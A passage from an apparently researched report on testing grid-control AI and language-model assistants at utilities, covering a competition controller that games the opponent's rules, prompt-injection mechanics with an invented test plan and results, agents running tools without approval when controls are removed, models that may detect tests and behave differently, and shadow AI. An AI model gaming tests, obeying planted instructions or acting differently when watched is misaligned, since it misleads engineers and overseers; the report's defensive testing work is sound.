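A controller can also do well in a test by exploiting the test's rules. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe their entry in the 2026 L2RPN competition, which AI4REALNET ran on a 118-bus grid with 186 lines. Each scenario lasted a week. In each of three regions, an opponent tried to disconnect a line about every 32 hours, favouring heavily loaded lines. The disconnections usually lasted around two hours.

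The controller used standard grid calculations to pick promising actions, simulated each one ten minutes ahead and chose the best, with no learned decision rule. It completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios and scored 64.39. In the earlier validation round, it completed fewer scenarios (184 of 208) but scored higher (72.93). The researchers have not yet found out why.

Under the competition's rules, the opponent cancelled an attack on a region if any line it could target there was already out of service. The controller therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever the grid was not too heavily loaded. Across 764 practice scenarios, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. A real attacker would choose another line, and the grid would have less spare capacity to cope with the loss.

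Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose the trick and measure its effect separately. The controller completed 706 of the 764 practice scenarios with the trick and 679 without it. The second figure is better evidence of how well the controller withstands attacks, because without the trick it faced about three attacks a week instead of one every three months. Any report of such a test should give the number of attacks that took place as well as the number of blackouts.

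Adding learned components to earlier versions of the controller brought no detectable improvement. Zetto and colleagues, who built a learned controller, also concluded that reinforcement learning was not enough without some hand-written rules. A utility considering a learned controller should therefore test it against a good conventional one, which could also serve as its fallback. A controller that does nothing is too weak a baseline, since it got through only 152 of the 764 practice scenarios.

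### Choosing which customers to disconnect

Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the grid, is usually a last resort. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (Tackett, Francis and colleagues, 2025) studies its use against instability attacks, in which an attacker creates false feedback between parts of the grid so that small disturbances grow. Utilities generally decide in advance which loads to shed, but in the paper's simulations, disconnecting the same load stopped one attack and made another worse.

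Researchers trained a classifier on simulated attacks on a 14-bus grid. It learned from labelled examples, unlike a reinforcement-learning controller. It reads ten seconds of measurements and predicts, for each load, whether disconnecting it would stabilise the grid. Each label came from simulating the disconnection and checking whether the grid stabilised, so the classifier's errors relate more directly to the state of the grid than a forecasting model's do.

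The reported F1 score, averaged over both answers, is 0.92. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 1,962 of the 2,561 test cases were unstable, so always answering "unstable" would have been right 77% of the time. For the 599 cases where disconnection would work, F1 was 0.79, and the classifier found 68% of them, or about 407. When it recommended a disconnection, it was right 95% of the time, which implies about 21 wrong recommendations. Tackett and colleagues chose this cautious setting because a wrong recommendation cuts off customers without stopping the attack.

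Because of problems with the simulation, the study could use only about half of the possible combinations of attack and load. For some attacks, no single disconnection worked. The study also didn't test what happens if the attacker falsifies the classifier's readings, though it assumes that the attacker controls at least two points on the grid. A follow-up test should measure how often the classifier's advice makes the instability worse when the attacker alters readings at those points.

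The classifier also needs rapid measurements from the whole grid, and Tackett and colleagues acknowledge that many existing systems collect data too slowly. A simulation that gives the model every reading instantly cannot test whether the advice would arrive in time.

### Emulated control networks and STAISYS

Emulation adds the computers and communications that a simple grid simulation leaves out. Real control-room software runs on virtual machines, which exchange messages over a virtual network using the same protocols as a real utility. *SCEPTRE* (Sahakian, Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes the emulation system of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. In this system, virtual relays and controllers read voltages and power flows from a grid simulation. If a relay or controller opens a breaker, the simulation recalculates the flows, and the operator's screen shows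 the result.

Testers can use such a system to check whether an attacker who breaks into one computer can reach the readings that a model uses, and whether operators would see anything wrong. The National Laboratory of the Rockies has a similar facility, the ARIES Cyber Range, where it attacks AI models built to detect and counter attacks on groups of small energy resources.

Emulation is cheaper and more flexible than a physical testbed, and most SCEPTRE models fit on one mid-sized server. But SCEPTRE's virtual devices are usually generic, so a test can miss a flaw specific to one manufacturer's relay. The emulated network also runs in real time, which limits how many scenarios testers can try.

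Serious failures may be rare, so the number of scenarios matters. If testers choose 300 attack scenarios at random and each has a probability *p* of causing a blackout, the chance of seeing no blackouts is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. Testers who see none can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 scenarios without a blackout. If each lasted an hour, the tests would take 125 days on one copy of the emulated grid, or five days on 25 copies. By contrast, the controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues needed about 84 seconds of computing time for each simulated week in the 2026 L2RPN validation round.

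Sandia's STAISYS project, which the Department of Energy funds through AI-FORTS, aims to run such tests on AI at scale. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, the researchers will build AI into emulated energy systems and simulate attacks on it. They plan to develop realistic threat models and "AI kill chains", which set out the stages of an attack. They also plan to design statistical evaluations that measure the impact of different kinds of attack and the uncertainty in each estimate.

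Few of the published studies report that uncertainty well, so the plan addresses a gap. Sandia described the plan in August 2026 and does not appear to have published results yet. The choice of scenarios will matter as much as their number, because random attacks can miss the worst case.

### Real devices connected to a simulated grid

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real equipment, such as a relay or an inverter, to a simulated grid. (An inverter connects solar panels or batteries to the grid.) The simulator runs in real time and sends the device the signals it would receive in service, and the device's response changes the simulated grid. Testers can see how a particular product handles late messages or unusual voltages without risking a blackout.

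*ROAM* (2026) used this method for a moving target defence trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The defence then ran without retraining on a testbed representing a 118-bus grid. Each change to the defence took less than 18 milliseconds on average and left a "blind window" that averaged 2.6% of the decision cycle. These timings suggest that the defence can keep up with a real system, but they do not show how much unserved energy it would prevent. *ROAM* also trained an attacker that responded to the defence's latest move. This attacker exposed weaknesses that depended on the grid's layout and that fixed attack scenarios could not reveal.

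Sandia National Laboratories took an AI voltage controller from simulation to commercial inverters in the laboratory, and then to two field sites in Lubbock, Texas. Project engineer Rachid Darbali-Zamora says in Sandia's *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* that simulations "don't really capture" communication problems. In the laboratory, the researchers could check whether the controller still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed down.

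In the field, the researchers compared a full day with the controller on to a full day with it off. Voltage at the site typically ran about 5% above normal, and the controller brought it closer to the target, though Sandia does not say by how much. Weather and demand differ from day to day, so two days are weak evidence. The researchers could have learned more by switching the controller on and off on randomly chosen days over several weeks. The field test also did not include an attack, which would be hard to justify at a site with working equipment.

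Hardware-in-the-loop tests still rely on a simulation for the rest of the grid. If the simulator's model of a line or generator is wrong, the real device will work properly but respond to conditions that differ from those on the actual grid. Each extra device also adds cost and wiring, so testers usually include only the few they most need to check.

### Idaho's full-scale test grid

At Idaho National Laboratory, testers can use a real grid that supplies no ordinary customers. The laboratory's *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026) lists 16 miles of dedicated transmission line and 5 miles of distribution line on an 890-square-mile desert site. The transmission equipment can operate at 69 to 345 kilovolts. The laboratory says nearly $40 million has been invested in the test grid.

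Staff at the laboratory's range can cause live electrical faults and watch how relays, transformers and control systems respond together, in desert heat or winter cold. If a manipulated model sent a harmful command, they could measure the physical effects directly, including any damage that a simulator's equations leave out. Such tests would be a useful addition to the laboratory's TAIGR project, which tests AI products for the grid. The laboratory's description of the range includes no measured results for AI under attack.

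Even this grid is too small to reproduce a blackout that spreads across a region, and it can't match every utility's mix of equipment and customers. Crews have to reconfigure lines between tests and may have to replace damaged equipment, so they can't run thousands of scenarios. A utility would get the most from the range by first simulating attacks to find the few that cause the most unserved energy, then repeating those on real equipment.

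## Testing language-model assistants and agents

Unlike a load forecaster, which takes in numbers, the example utility's switching assistant takes in text: the engineer's request, old switching plans, maintenance reports and suppliers' manuals. A sentence in any of these could change the plan the assistant drafts. The assistant can also draft a dangerous plan without an attacker, and testing the LLM alone would miss many of the causes.

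### Testing the whole arrangement

An LLM by itself only turns text into more text. An assistant's behavior also depends on the developer's standing instructions, the documents it can search, the tools it can call and those tools' permissions. The LLM therefore needs to be tested together with all of these.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) measured how much a model's score depends on its harness, the program that gives it a task, runs its tools and collects its answer. The benchmark has 41 short engineering problems, such as calculating fault currents, and a program recalculates the physics and scores each answer from 0 to 1. Four models attempted the problems in two harnesses. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 in the first harness and 0.44 in the second, and the other three models also scored lower in the second. Each combination of model and harness ran only once, but a gap of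 0.34 is too large to be mostly chance.

An agent's accuracy also depends on its tools. In *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*, Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with and without specialist tools on 30 of the study's harder questions about US electricity markets. Without the tools, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 48% to 25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 54% to 33%.

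A test report should record the model version, instructions, document collection, tools and permissions. If any of these changes, for example when the supplier updates the model, the old results become weaker evidence.

### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection works because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it has to read as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can type instructions directly into the assistant, which is called direct injection, or hide them in something the assistant will read later, such as an email or a work order, which is called indirect injection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) explains that hidden text can change which tool an agent's model chooses and what values it enters.

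A model can handle an openly harmful request by refusing it, but refusal doesn't solve indirect injection, because the user's request is legitimate. *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that the agent has to ignore the instruction planted in a document and still use the rest of the document.

Such instructions are already on the public web. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages. Roughly 70% of the instances were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Only about one address in 100,000 contained such instructions, and few of them are likely to concern utilities. But a utility may gain little by letting its assistant search the web. In tests by EPRI (2026), web search improved models' scores on power-sector questions by only about 2–4%.

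### From a planted sentence to a switching plan

The example utility can test its assistant on an isolated copy with no connection to the control network. The tester writes a maintenance report about an invented substation and includes an instruction for any AI that reads it. The instruction is to add a step in which the crew checks the label on cabinet Z9, which does not exist. The step is harmless, but it is unlikely to appear in a plan unless the assistant has followed that instruction. An engineer then asks the assistant for a plan to take a line at that substation out of service, and the assistant finds the report and drafts the plan.

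Suppose the tester does this 200 times, with different reports and wordings. The table shows invented results.

| Stage | Control | Planted instructions that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| The report enters the document collection | A filter for text addressed to an AI | 120 of 200 |
| The assistant drafts the plan | Standing instructions to treat documents only as information | 12 |
| Conventional software checks the draft | Comparison of each step with the equipment register and safety rules | 2 |
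| An engineer reviews the draft | Comparison with the network diagram | 0 |

The assistant followed 12 of the 120 instructions it read (10%), but zero false steps reached a crew. The utility needs both figures because the zero depended on an engineer catching two bad drafts. An engineer who catches 90% of bad drafts would catch both only 81% of the time.

The software check is the most important place to stop the planted step. The filter and the standing instructions both depend on how the attacker words the sentence, and a tired engineer can miss it. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compared a text filter with a check on consequences, using a simulated 14-bus grid. In 500 attacked trials, 421 of the proposed commands were unsafe. The text filter, which looked for known warning signs, let 210 of these through, while a program that calculated the power flows after each command let none through.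 The commands came from a random generator set to choose unsafe ones 84% of the time, so the study compares controls and does not measure how easily an LLM is fooled. The study also used the same grid model to label commands as unsafe, so the zero mainly confirms that the program worked as designed.

The utility needs software that checks the order of the steps in a plan: disconnect the line, test that it is dead, earth it, then start work. A power-flow check would not protect the crews, because the flows look normal even when a plan omits the earthing step. Checking the order is much easier if the assistant writes in a fixed format. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) describes an LLM that proposes which lines to open during wildfire shutoffs, in a form that grid software can read and verify.

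The tester should also repeat each request with the planted sentence removed and record whether the plans are good. An assistant that ignored every document would pass the injection test but draft useless plans. *DefenseComposer* (2026) separately records whether the attacker's goal succeeded, whether the agent finished the user's task, and which tool calls changed something. These tool calls can reveal an attack that only partly succeeded.

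Testers should not rely on the assistant's own summary of what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which, for most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. An engineer who read only that reply would usually have missed a successful attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most outside attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

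### Invented facts

An assistant's draft plan might leave out the earthing step for different reasons. A document the assistant read may have contained a planted instruction to omit it. The assistant may have invented a record that the line was already earthed, or dropped the step because the engineer had asked for a shorter plan. The plan would look the same in each case, but a better document filter would help only in the first.

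To measure invention, the tester uses ordinary requests with known answers, along with requests for information that the documents do not contain. The right response to the latter is that the record is missing. (Participants in Ofgem's Reg Lab had a similar concern when they asked for labels on inferred equipment data.)

Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a control-room assistant on a simulation of the Greek transmission network. The assistant's LLM refers to each calculated result by a label, and conventional software fills in the number, unit and time. Every number was supported in all 199 answers from this system. When the researchers removed the control software and gave the same model the raw results, every number was supported in only 107 of 273 answers (39%), and the model made up values in all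 30 runs where the data was missing.

The guarantee covers only numbers. The LLM still writes the words around them, so the assistant could quote a voltage correctly but wrongly call it safe. EPRI could run the same comparison on aLLarMa to support its claim that the tool's guardrails eliminate hallucinations.

A model can also answer correctly but cite the wrong source or none. Akinpelu and colleagues asked 61 questions in two versions, one of which named the source to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about equally accurate on both (69% with the source named and 71% without), but its score for citing real and suitable sources fell from 3.9 to 1.8 out of 5 when the question didn't name one. Testers should therefore score citations separately from accuracy, because an engineer who cannot trace a claim has to verify it independently.

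Sandia's GANDALF project, which the Department of Energy funds through AI-FORTS, will use LLMs to detect anomalies in grid data and write explanations of them. It builds on C2E2, a project that helps operators detect cyber threats and locate their source, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026). Sandia National Laboratories plans to measure GANDALF's accuracy and speed and to develop methods for quantifying hallucinations, but has not described those methods. The explanations would need their own test, because an alarm can be correct while its explanation names the wrong relay. One simple measure would be the share of factual claims in each explanation that the grid data supports.

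### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent asked to draft a plan might also email it to the crew. This can happen without an attacker or false information. The cause is often excessive permission, meaning that a developer has given the agent more access than its task requires. The example utility's assistant cannot operate a switch, but it might be able to send messages or overwrite an approved plan.

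The tester first lists everything each of the agent's tools can do. The tester then makes requests meant to get the agent to exceed its limits, for instance by claiming that a manager has already approved an action, and checks the log of tool calls to see what the agent did.

When Mylonas and colleagues ran tests of this kind, their model under attack proposed tools outside its permitted list in 15 runs, and the control software blocked every one. To check that the block worked, they added a harmless decoy tool that was not on the list. The software blocked the decoy when the list was on and let it run when the list was off.

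With the control software removed, all 45 runs that required an operator's approval went ahead without approval. The risk was limited because the operator had asked for the action in 36 of those runs, and the actions were simulations and forecasts, which cannot cause a blackout. Still, the result shows that the safeguard came entirely from the software, so telling an agent to ask first is a poor substitute for a tool that won't run without a single-use approval code.

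### What fixed benchmarks have found

Published scores vary widely between types of power-sector task. EPRI found that leading models scored 83–86% on multiple-choice questions, about 27 percentage points lower on open-ended questions, and 46–71% on expert-level open-ended questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on Akinpelu and colleagues' 243 market tasks, at 62%, though they ran all the models on low reasoning settings to limit costs. Trashchenkov's best agents scored 0.97 out of 1 on the public set of engineering problems.

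*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder search problem. Agents had to find the 20 worst of 1,035 possible double line outages on a simulated grid, but could run the full calculation for only 80. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the worst 20 on average, while a simple rule that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52%. GPT-5.5's results had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across eight versions of the grid, so a single run could have made it look much better or worse. Another model, Command-R, found 13% of the worst outages but usually failed to submit its report, so only 2% counted. The benchmark penalises agents for dangerous outages that they leave out or report without a calculation, because an engineer might take the report as an all-clear.

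*PowerBench* (2026) reports that agents did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. Many failures came after the agents had retrieved the right evidence, so giving them more documents would not fix all of these failures.

A fixed benchmark can also be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's fault-location problems, three agents gave the same correct answer, but the scoring program rejected it because of an error in the program. The program's own checks had missed the error because they used the same code. Trashchenkov now treats a failure shared by every agent as a possible fault in the test.

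### Stormbreaker's two methods

The US Department of Energy, which has a testbed for LLMs and agents called Stormbreaker, has a broader objection to fixed benchmarks. These usually give different models the same set of challenges, which allows a fair comparison of the models. But the department says the results also depend on the system instructions, the user's prompts, guidance on particular skills, the available tools and the target environment. A benchmark that holds all of these fixed may poorly predict how the system will perform when they change in use.

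Stormbreaker's first method, configuration transfer, varies one or more components in a controlled experiment and measures the effect. The example utility could run the same 200 requests with and without suppliers' manuals in the document collection, changing nothing else. If 2% of drafts were faulty without the manuals and 6% were faulty with them, the manuals would be the likely cause.

Tests that change one component at a time can fail to show that two controls prevent the same failure. Mylonas and colleagues used two safeguards against unsupported numbers. One condensed the results before passing them to the model, and the other checked the finished answer. The researchers switched off each one in 132 runs. Unsupported numbers reached the operator in no runs without the first safeguard, one run without the second, and nine runs without either. Testers should therefore also remove safeguards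 in pairs, at least where both guard against the same failure.

The second method, limit discovery, makes a scenario harder until the system fails. The utility might ask for a plan covering one line, then two, then four, until the assistant starts to leave out steps. Rafy tested the power-flow check in a similar way, by making its data on line ratings less and less accurate. The check accepted 10% of unsafe commands when the real ratings were 5% lower than its data showed, 17% when they were 10% lower, and 30% when they were 20% lower. For a utility with old or doubtful line ratings, those figures are far more useful than the check's perfect score with accurate data.

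The limit will rarely be sharp. An assistant may succeed with four lines in one run and fail with three in the next, so testers need several runs at each level. They also need to choose the right kind of difficulty, because an assistant that handles eight ordinary lines may still fail on one with an unusual layout. The department has not published any results from Stormbreaker.

### How many trials are needed

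An LLM can answer the same question differently each time, so one success is weak evidence that it is reliable. EPRI runs each model three times on its benchmark and reports the median with a 95% confidence interval. Three runs are reasonable for comparing average scores over many questions, but detecting rare failures takes far more trials.

The reasoning about simulated blackouts also applies here. If the assistant gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate *p* is:

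*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

With no failures, the bound is 4.9% after 60 trials and 1.0% after 300, or roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials. If the example utility drafts 1,000 plans a year, 300 trials without a failure are compatible with up to about ten faulty drafts a year before anyone checks them. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The trials must be independent. If the utility tests 10 documents 30 times each, and the assistant always treats a given document the same way, the utility has only 10 independent trials, and the bound is 26% rather than 1%.

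Mylonas and colleagues' control software enforced its rules in all 1,416 runs across four models, which by the formula puts the failure rate below about 0.2%. But only one of the 118 tasks was an indirect prompt injection, and each model attempted it three times. With only those 12 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate for indirect prompt injection is 22%. Mylonas and colleagues caution that their bounds describe the fixed benchmark, because repeated runs of related tasks are not independent samples of real use.

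Comparing two configurations can take even more trials. The utility would need about 1,100 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in faulty drafts from 2% to 4%, but only about 75 of each to detect a rise from 5% to 20%. Such comparisons are therefore practical for finding large effects, but finding small ones means scoring many drafts, which is laborious unless software can do it.

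### Attackers who adapt and models that recognise a test

The bound applies only to cases like the ones in the test, and an attacker can keep changing the wording until an attack works. *IterInject* (2026) tested four models on 248 cases each. The original attacks succeeded in 19 of the 992 cases, or 2%. When the attacker could revise them after seeing how the model responded, they succeeded in 635, or 64%. A tester who used only the original attacks would have reported a low failure rate with a narrow confidence interval, and would have greatly underestimated how often an attacker who revises them succeeds.

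An attacker who can try repeatedly can still succeed even if each attempt rarely works. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 63%. Limiting who can add documents to the collection is therefore as important as the model's resistance to attacks.

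A better test gives the red team feedback and time. In *NRT-Bench* (2026), the attacker faces a team of five LLM operators running a simulated plant and gets a summary of the situation after every turn. The simulator measures harm by the loss of critical safety functions, so an alarming reply does not count unless it causes such a loss. Mylonas and colleagues report that extra guardrails helped some models more than others.

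More trials will not help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The reasoning of some LLMs includes comments that a scenario looks artificial, and an invented substation with tidy records might well prompt such comments. Suppose an assistant would follow planted instructions in 5% of real documents but never in a test it detected. It would pass all 300 trials, and the resulting upper bound of 1% would be a fifth of the true rate. The utility can reduce this risk by planting its test instructions in copies of real documents and by comparing the assistant's tool calls in tests with those in daily use, though neither step would prove that the assistant behaves the same way in both.

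Controls outside the model don't have this weakness, because conventional software applies the same rules whether or not the LLM has recognised a test. Testers can also examine these controls without an LLM, as Rafy did. The example utility could submit several hundred deliberately faulty switching plans, with different steps missing or out of order, to its software check and count how many it accepts.

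## Finding shadow AI and testing the controls against it

A company has to find its shadow AI before it can test it or plan for its wrong answers. The example utility knows about its switching assistant and can test it, but it may not know that an engineer is using a chatbot through a personal account. No single detection method finds all shadow AI.

### The forms it takes

Public chatbots are the most familiar form of shadow AI. Staff often use them through personal accounts, even where the company pays for a business version. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses data from LayerX, a browser security company that Akamai bought, and reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations took place under personal identities. Of the conversations under a company email address, 14% used a personal subscription. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside any business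 licence. Akamai says providers used data from these personal subscriptions to train public models, which could later leak it.

Browser extensions are small programs that run inside the browser and can often read the pages an employee opens, including internal ones. Akamai found an AI extension on the browsers of almost 18% of users at organisations with 1,000 to 2,500 employees. At the example utility, with 2,000 staff, that would be about 350 people. Nearly three-quarters of AI extensions requested permissions that Akamai rates as high or critical. About 42% of AI extensions requested permission to run scripts, compared with 15% of all extensions.

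Coding tools write programs and often run them on the employee's own computer. Netskope (2026), a company that sells security software, reports that 75% of its customer organisations now use the coding agent Claude Code, up from less than 1% a year earlier. Many of them have approved it, but when a tool spreads this fast, staff can easily start using it before it is approved. Staff can also run a model entirely on a laptop, and 41% of the organisations had users of Ollama, a free program for doing this.

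Shadow AI can arrive in a supplier's software update, without any employee choosing it. For example, a supplier might update its maintenance software with a new assistant that sends work orders to an LLM run by another company. The utility approved the software years ago, but nobody approved sending its data to that LLM.

Finally, an agent may use a company account. An employee can lend it their own login or create a separate account for it, which may stay active after the employee has left. ISA warns that platforms requiring little or no programming let almost anyone build such agents, which can then multiply across teams. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that just over 40% of organisations in one survey let agents access sensitive data and perform vital tasks.

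### From a substation to a chatbot and back

Firewalls between the office and OT networks do not stop people from carrying information across. According to the CISA-led guidance, companies typically use LLMs on business networks, possibly with data exported from OT.

Suppose an engineer at the example utility is reviewing a relay that should disconnect a line at 720 amps. The engineer exports the relay's settings and fault records to the office network through an approved transfer, as the job requires, then pastes them into a public chatbot and asks it to check the settings. An outside company now has the substation's name, the line's limits and the thresholds that trigger the line's protection.

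The chatbot's answer can do harm too. The relay measures the line current through a transformer that reduces it by a fixed ratio, here 120 to 1, so to operate at a line current of 720 amps it should be set to 720 / 120 = 6 amps. If the pasted records omit the ratio, the chatbot may use a ratio of 80 to 1 and recommend 9 amps. The relay would not operate until the line carried 9 × 120 = 1,080 amps, 50% too high. The engineer enters 9 amps in a settings file, a busy colleague signs it off, and the next approved transfer takes the file to the substation. If a fault then draws 900 amps, this relay will not respond. A backup relay may clear the fault, but probably later and by disconnecting more customers.

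Both transfers complied with the firewall rules. The colleague's review was the best chance of catching the error, provided that the colleague recalculated the setting rather than just checking that it looked plausible. CISA and its partner agencies advise that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions for OT, but this engineer would probably say that the chatbot had only checked some arithmetic.

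An agent on the engineer's laptop might read OT data without anyone copying it. *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out that modern AI tools can work within the permissions of whoever is logged in, and that engineers routinely connect to control dashboards and remote access portals. Food Engineering, a trade magazine, describes well-meaning employees who experiment with ChatGPT to "improve" the performance of control systems.

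A real case seems to have followed a similar route. In a session for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Teri Green describes how shadow AI bypassed network separation through people's ordinary work at a site close to industrial control systems. The site's defences did not detect it. The company regained its view of what was happening by applying five controls that SANS recommends for industrial systems: an incident response plan, a defensible network design, network monitoring, secure remote access and risk-based management of vulnerabilities. The public summary of the session omits the names of the company and the tool, and any information on whether equipment was damaged or people were hurt. The case is evidence that shadow AI can get past network separation, but it does not show how often this happens or how much damage results.

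### Where the 47% figure comes from

Poland Insight's *Shadow AI Emerges as a Major Security Risk for Energy Companies* reports that as many as 47% of users rely on AI tools outside the control of IT departments. This figure covers all industries, not just energy companies.

It comes from the 2026 edition of Netskope's Cloud and Threat Report. The Polish article names a different Netskope report, from 2025, which estimated that over half of AI app adoption was shadow AI, according to Electronics Media's *Netskope Threat Labs*. Several of the article's other numbers match the 2026 edition, such as 223 incidents a month at the average organisation. Its figure of at least a dozen AI applications at the average company does not, since the 2026 edition gives eight.

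Netskope measured AI use from its customers' network traffic, rather than by survey, from October 2024 to October 2025. Among people who used generative AI, 47% used a personal AI app, down from 78% a year earlier. That 47% includes 9% who also used a company account, so 38% used only personal apps. The other 62% had a company account.

The share of all staff is much smaller, but uncertain. In the same report, 15% of users at the average organisation used AI apps each month. If 47% of those used personal apps, that is about 7% of all staff, or 140 people at the example utility. The figures in Netskope's newer report, from July 2026, imply a much higher share. There, 59% of staff at the median organisation used AI each week, and 44% of AI users used personal apps (30% used only personal apps and 14% used both kinds). Multiplying 59% by 44% gives 26% of staff, or 520 people.

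Only part of that increase can be real. The newer report puts weekly AI use in mid-2025 at 34%, more than twice the older report's monthly figure for a period that includes those months. Netskope evidently changed what it counts or which customers it includes.

Akamai and Netskope both report 47%, but this is a coincidence, since Akamai counted conversations and Netskope counted people. The Polish article also attributes a figure of 71% of employees to Microsoft, but doesn't give the study, country or sample needed to check it.

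### What staff say in surveys

The nearest thing to a survey of energy staff is one by the technology company TrustedTech, which gives results by sector but combines utilities with manufacturing (Lagonsin, 2026, *It & telecoms workers most likely to use shadow AI*). The other surveys are more general. *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* (HCAMag) reports on one by the computer maker Lenovo, *Lurking in the shadows* (Journal of Accountancy) on one by the news site Cybernews, and *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) on one that Wakefield Research conducted for the software company PagerDuty. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) gives a figure for the public sector.

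| Reported by | Who answered | What they said they do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | Government professionals | Use AI tools that their organisation has not sanctioned | 27% |
| HCAMag | 6,000 employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Use AI without IT oversight | Up to a third |
| Lagonsin | Manufacturing and utilities staff, among 2,001 UK and US employees | Use unapproved AI tools | 52% |
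| Journal of Accountancy | Over 1,000 US employees | Use AI tools that their company has not formally approved | 59% |
| Udinmwen | 1,250 office workers | Secretly use banned AI tools | Two-thirds |

Secret use of banned tools has the highest figure, although it should be the rarest of these behaviours because every banned tool is also an unapproved one. The wording of the questions and the choice of respondents must account for much of the spread, so a difference of ten points between two surveys means little. Most of the sponsors also sell technology and benefit from publicity about the problem. Even the lowest figure, though, would mean hundreds of people at a company the size of the example utility.

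Surveys of energy companies' managers cover AI controls but not how many staff use shadow AI. In Grant Thornton's *Energy insights* (2026), 74% of energy leaders said that AI controls existed but that the evidence for them was fragmented, and only 17% said they were ready for an independent audit of AI governance. In the Kiteworks survey, five of the 22 energy respondents (23%) said they monitored a central gateway for AI data, but only four (18%) said they had one, so at least one respondent probably understood the two questions differently.

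### Evidence of harm

Accidental disclosure is the best-documented harm. Akamai recounts press reports from early 2026 that a US government official had put internal CISA documents into a public AI service. The official was using the service for routine work, and the documents were not classified.

In Netskope's newer report, the average organisation detected 69 attempts a week to send data to AI tools against company policy, up from 44 a year earlier. The true number is probably higher, because half the organisations in the previous report had no enforceable data policy for AI apps and so could not detect violations.

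It is harder to show that AI leads to break-ins. Netwrix (2026), which sells identity security software, surveyed 2,317 IT and security professionals at 1,889 organisations early in the year. Where AI had greatly increased the number of accounts needing access, 43% of organisations reported a breach in the past 12 months, compared with 11% where it had not materially changed access. The gap remained among organisations with better security practices. But companies that adopt AI quickly may also be larger, have more systems exposed to the internet or be better at noticing breaches. The comparison also covers approved AI, so it does not show the effect of shadow AI alone. Only 20% of organisations said they fully monitored employees' use of shadow AI, which is a more useful finding for this purpose. Netwrix did not publish a separate figure for energy.

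Energy companies seem to have trouble securing accounts in general. Oil Review Middle East's *71% of organisations reported minimum one identity breach last year* describes a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders by the security company Sophos, in which 80% of energy, oil, gas and utility respondents reported at least one breach involving a compromised identity, the highest rate of any sector. According to Sophos' *State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), poor management of accounts that belong to software was a root cause in 41% of successful identity breaches across all sectors. Forgotten agents could make this worse, but Sophos did not count how many breaches involved them.

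### Six ways to look

*Network and proxy logs.* Office computers usually reach the web through a proxy, a server that records the addresses they contact. The security team can compare these records with a list of known AI services. The list needs constant updating, since Netskope went from tracking 317 generative AI apps to more than 1,600 in a year. It should also include the addresses that programs use, because an agent can contact a model provider without anyone opening a chatbot's web page. The logs will miss phones on a mobile network and models that run on a laptop. An address also may not show whether someone used a personal account or what they typed. Companies can add filters that search outgoing data for sensitive material, but Akamai warns that these match known patterns and that staff tend to paste fragments. A filter that recognises a complete relay settings file may let through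 three numbers copied from it.

Software that manages company laptops can list installed programs and browser extensions, including coding tools and locally run models. It cannot list what is on contractors' laptops or home computers, and it may miss computers at power stations and substations. TrustedSec's *We've Seen This Movie* warns of AI models on the plant floor that the central security team cannot see. OT staff should search those sites themselves, using equipment records and site visits, because an office scanning tool could disrupt old control equipment.

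*Account permissions.* When an employee connects an AI note-taker to the company calendar, the sign-in system records the permission. Administrators can review these permissions along with the accounts and access keys that belong to software. This is the best way to find agents, but Sophos found that only 34% of organisations regularly audit software accounts or change their credentials. The records don't show tools that staff use through personal accounts, and they don't distinguish an agent using an employee's login from the employee.

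Card statements and expense claims reveal paid AI subscriptions, sometimes months after they began. They don't show free tools or new AI features in products that the company already pays for.

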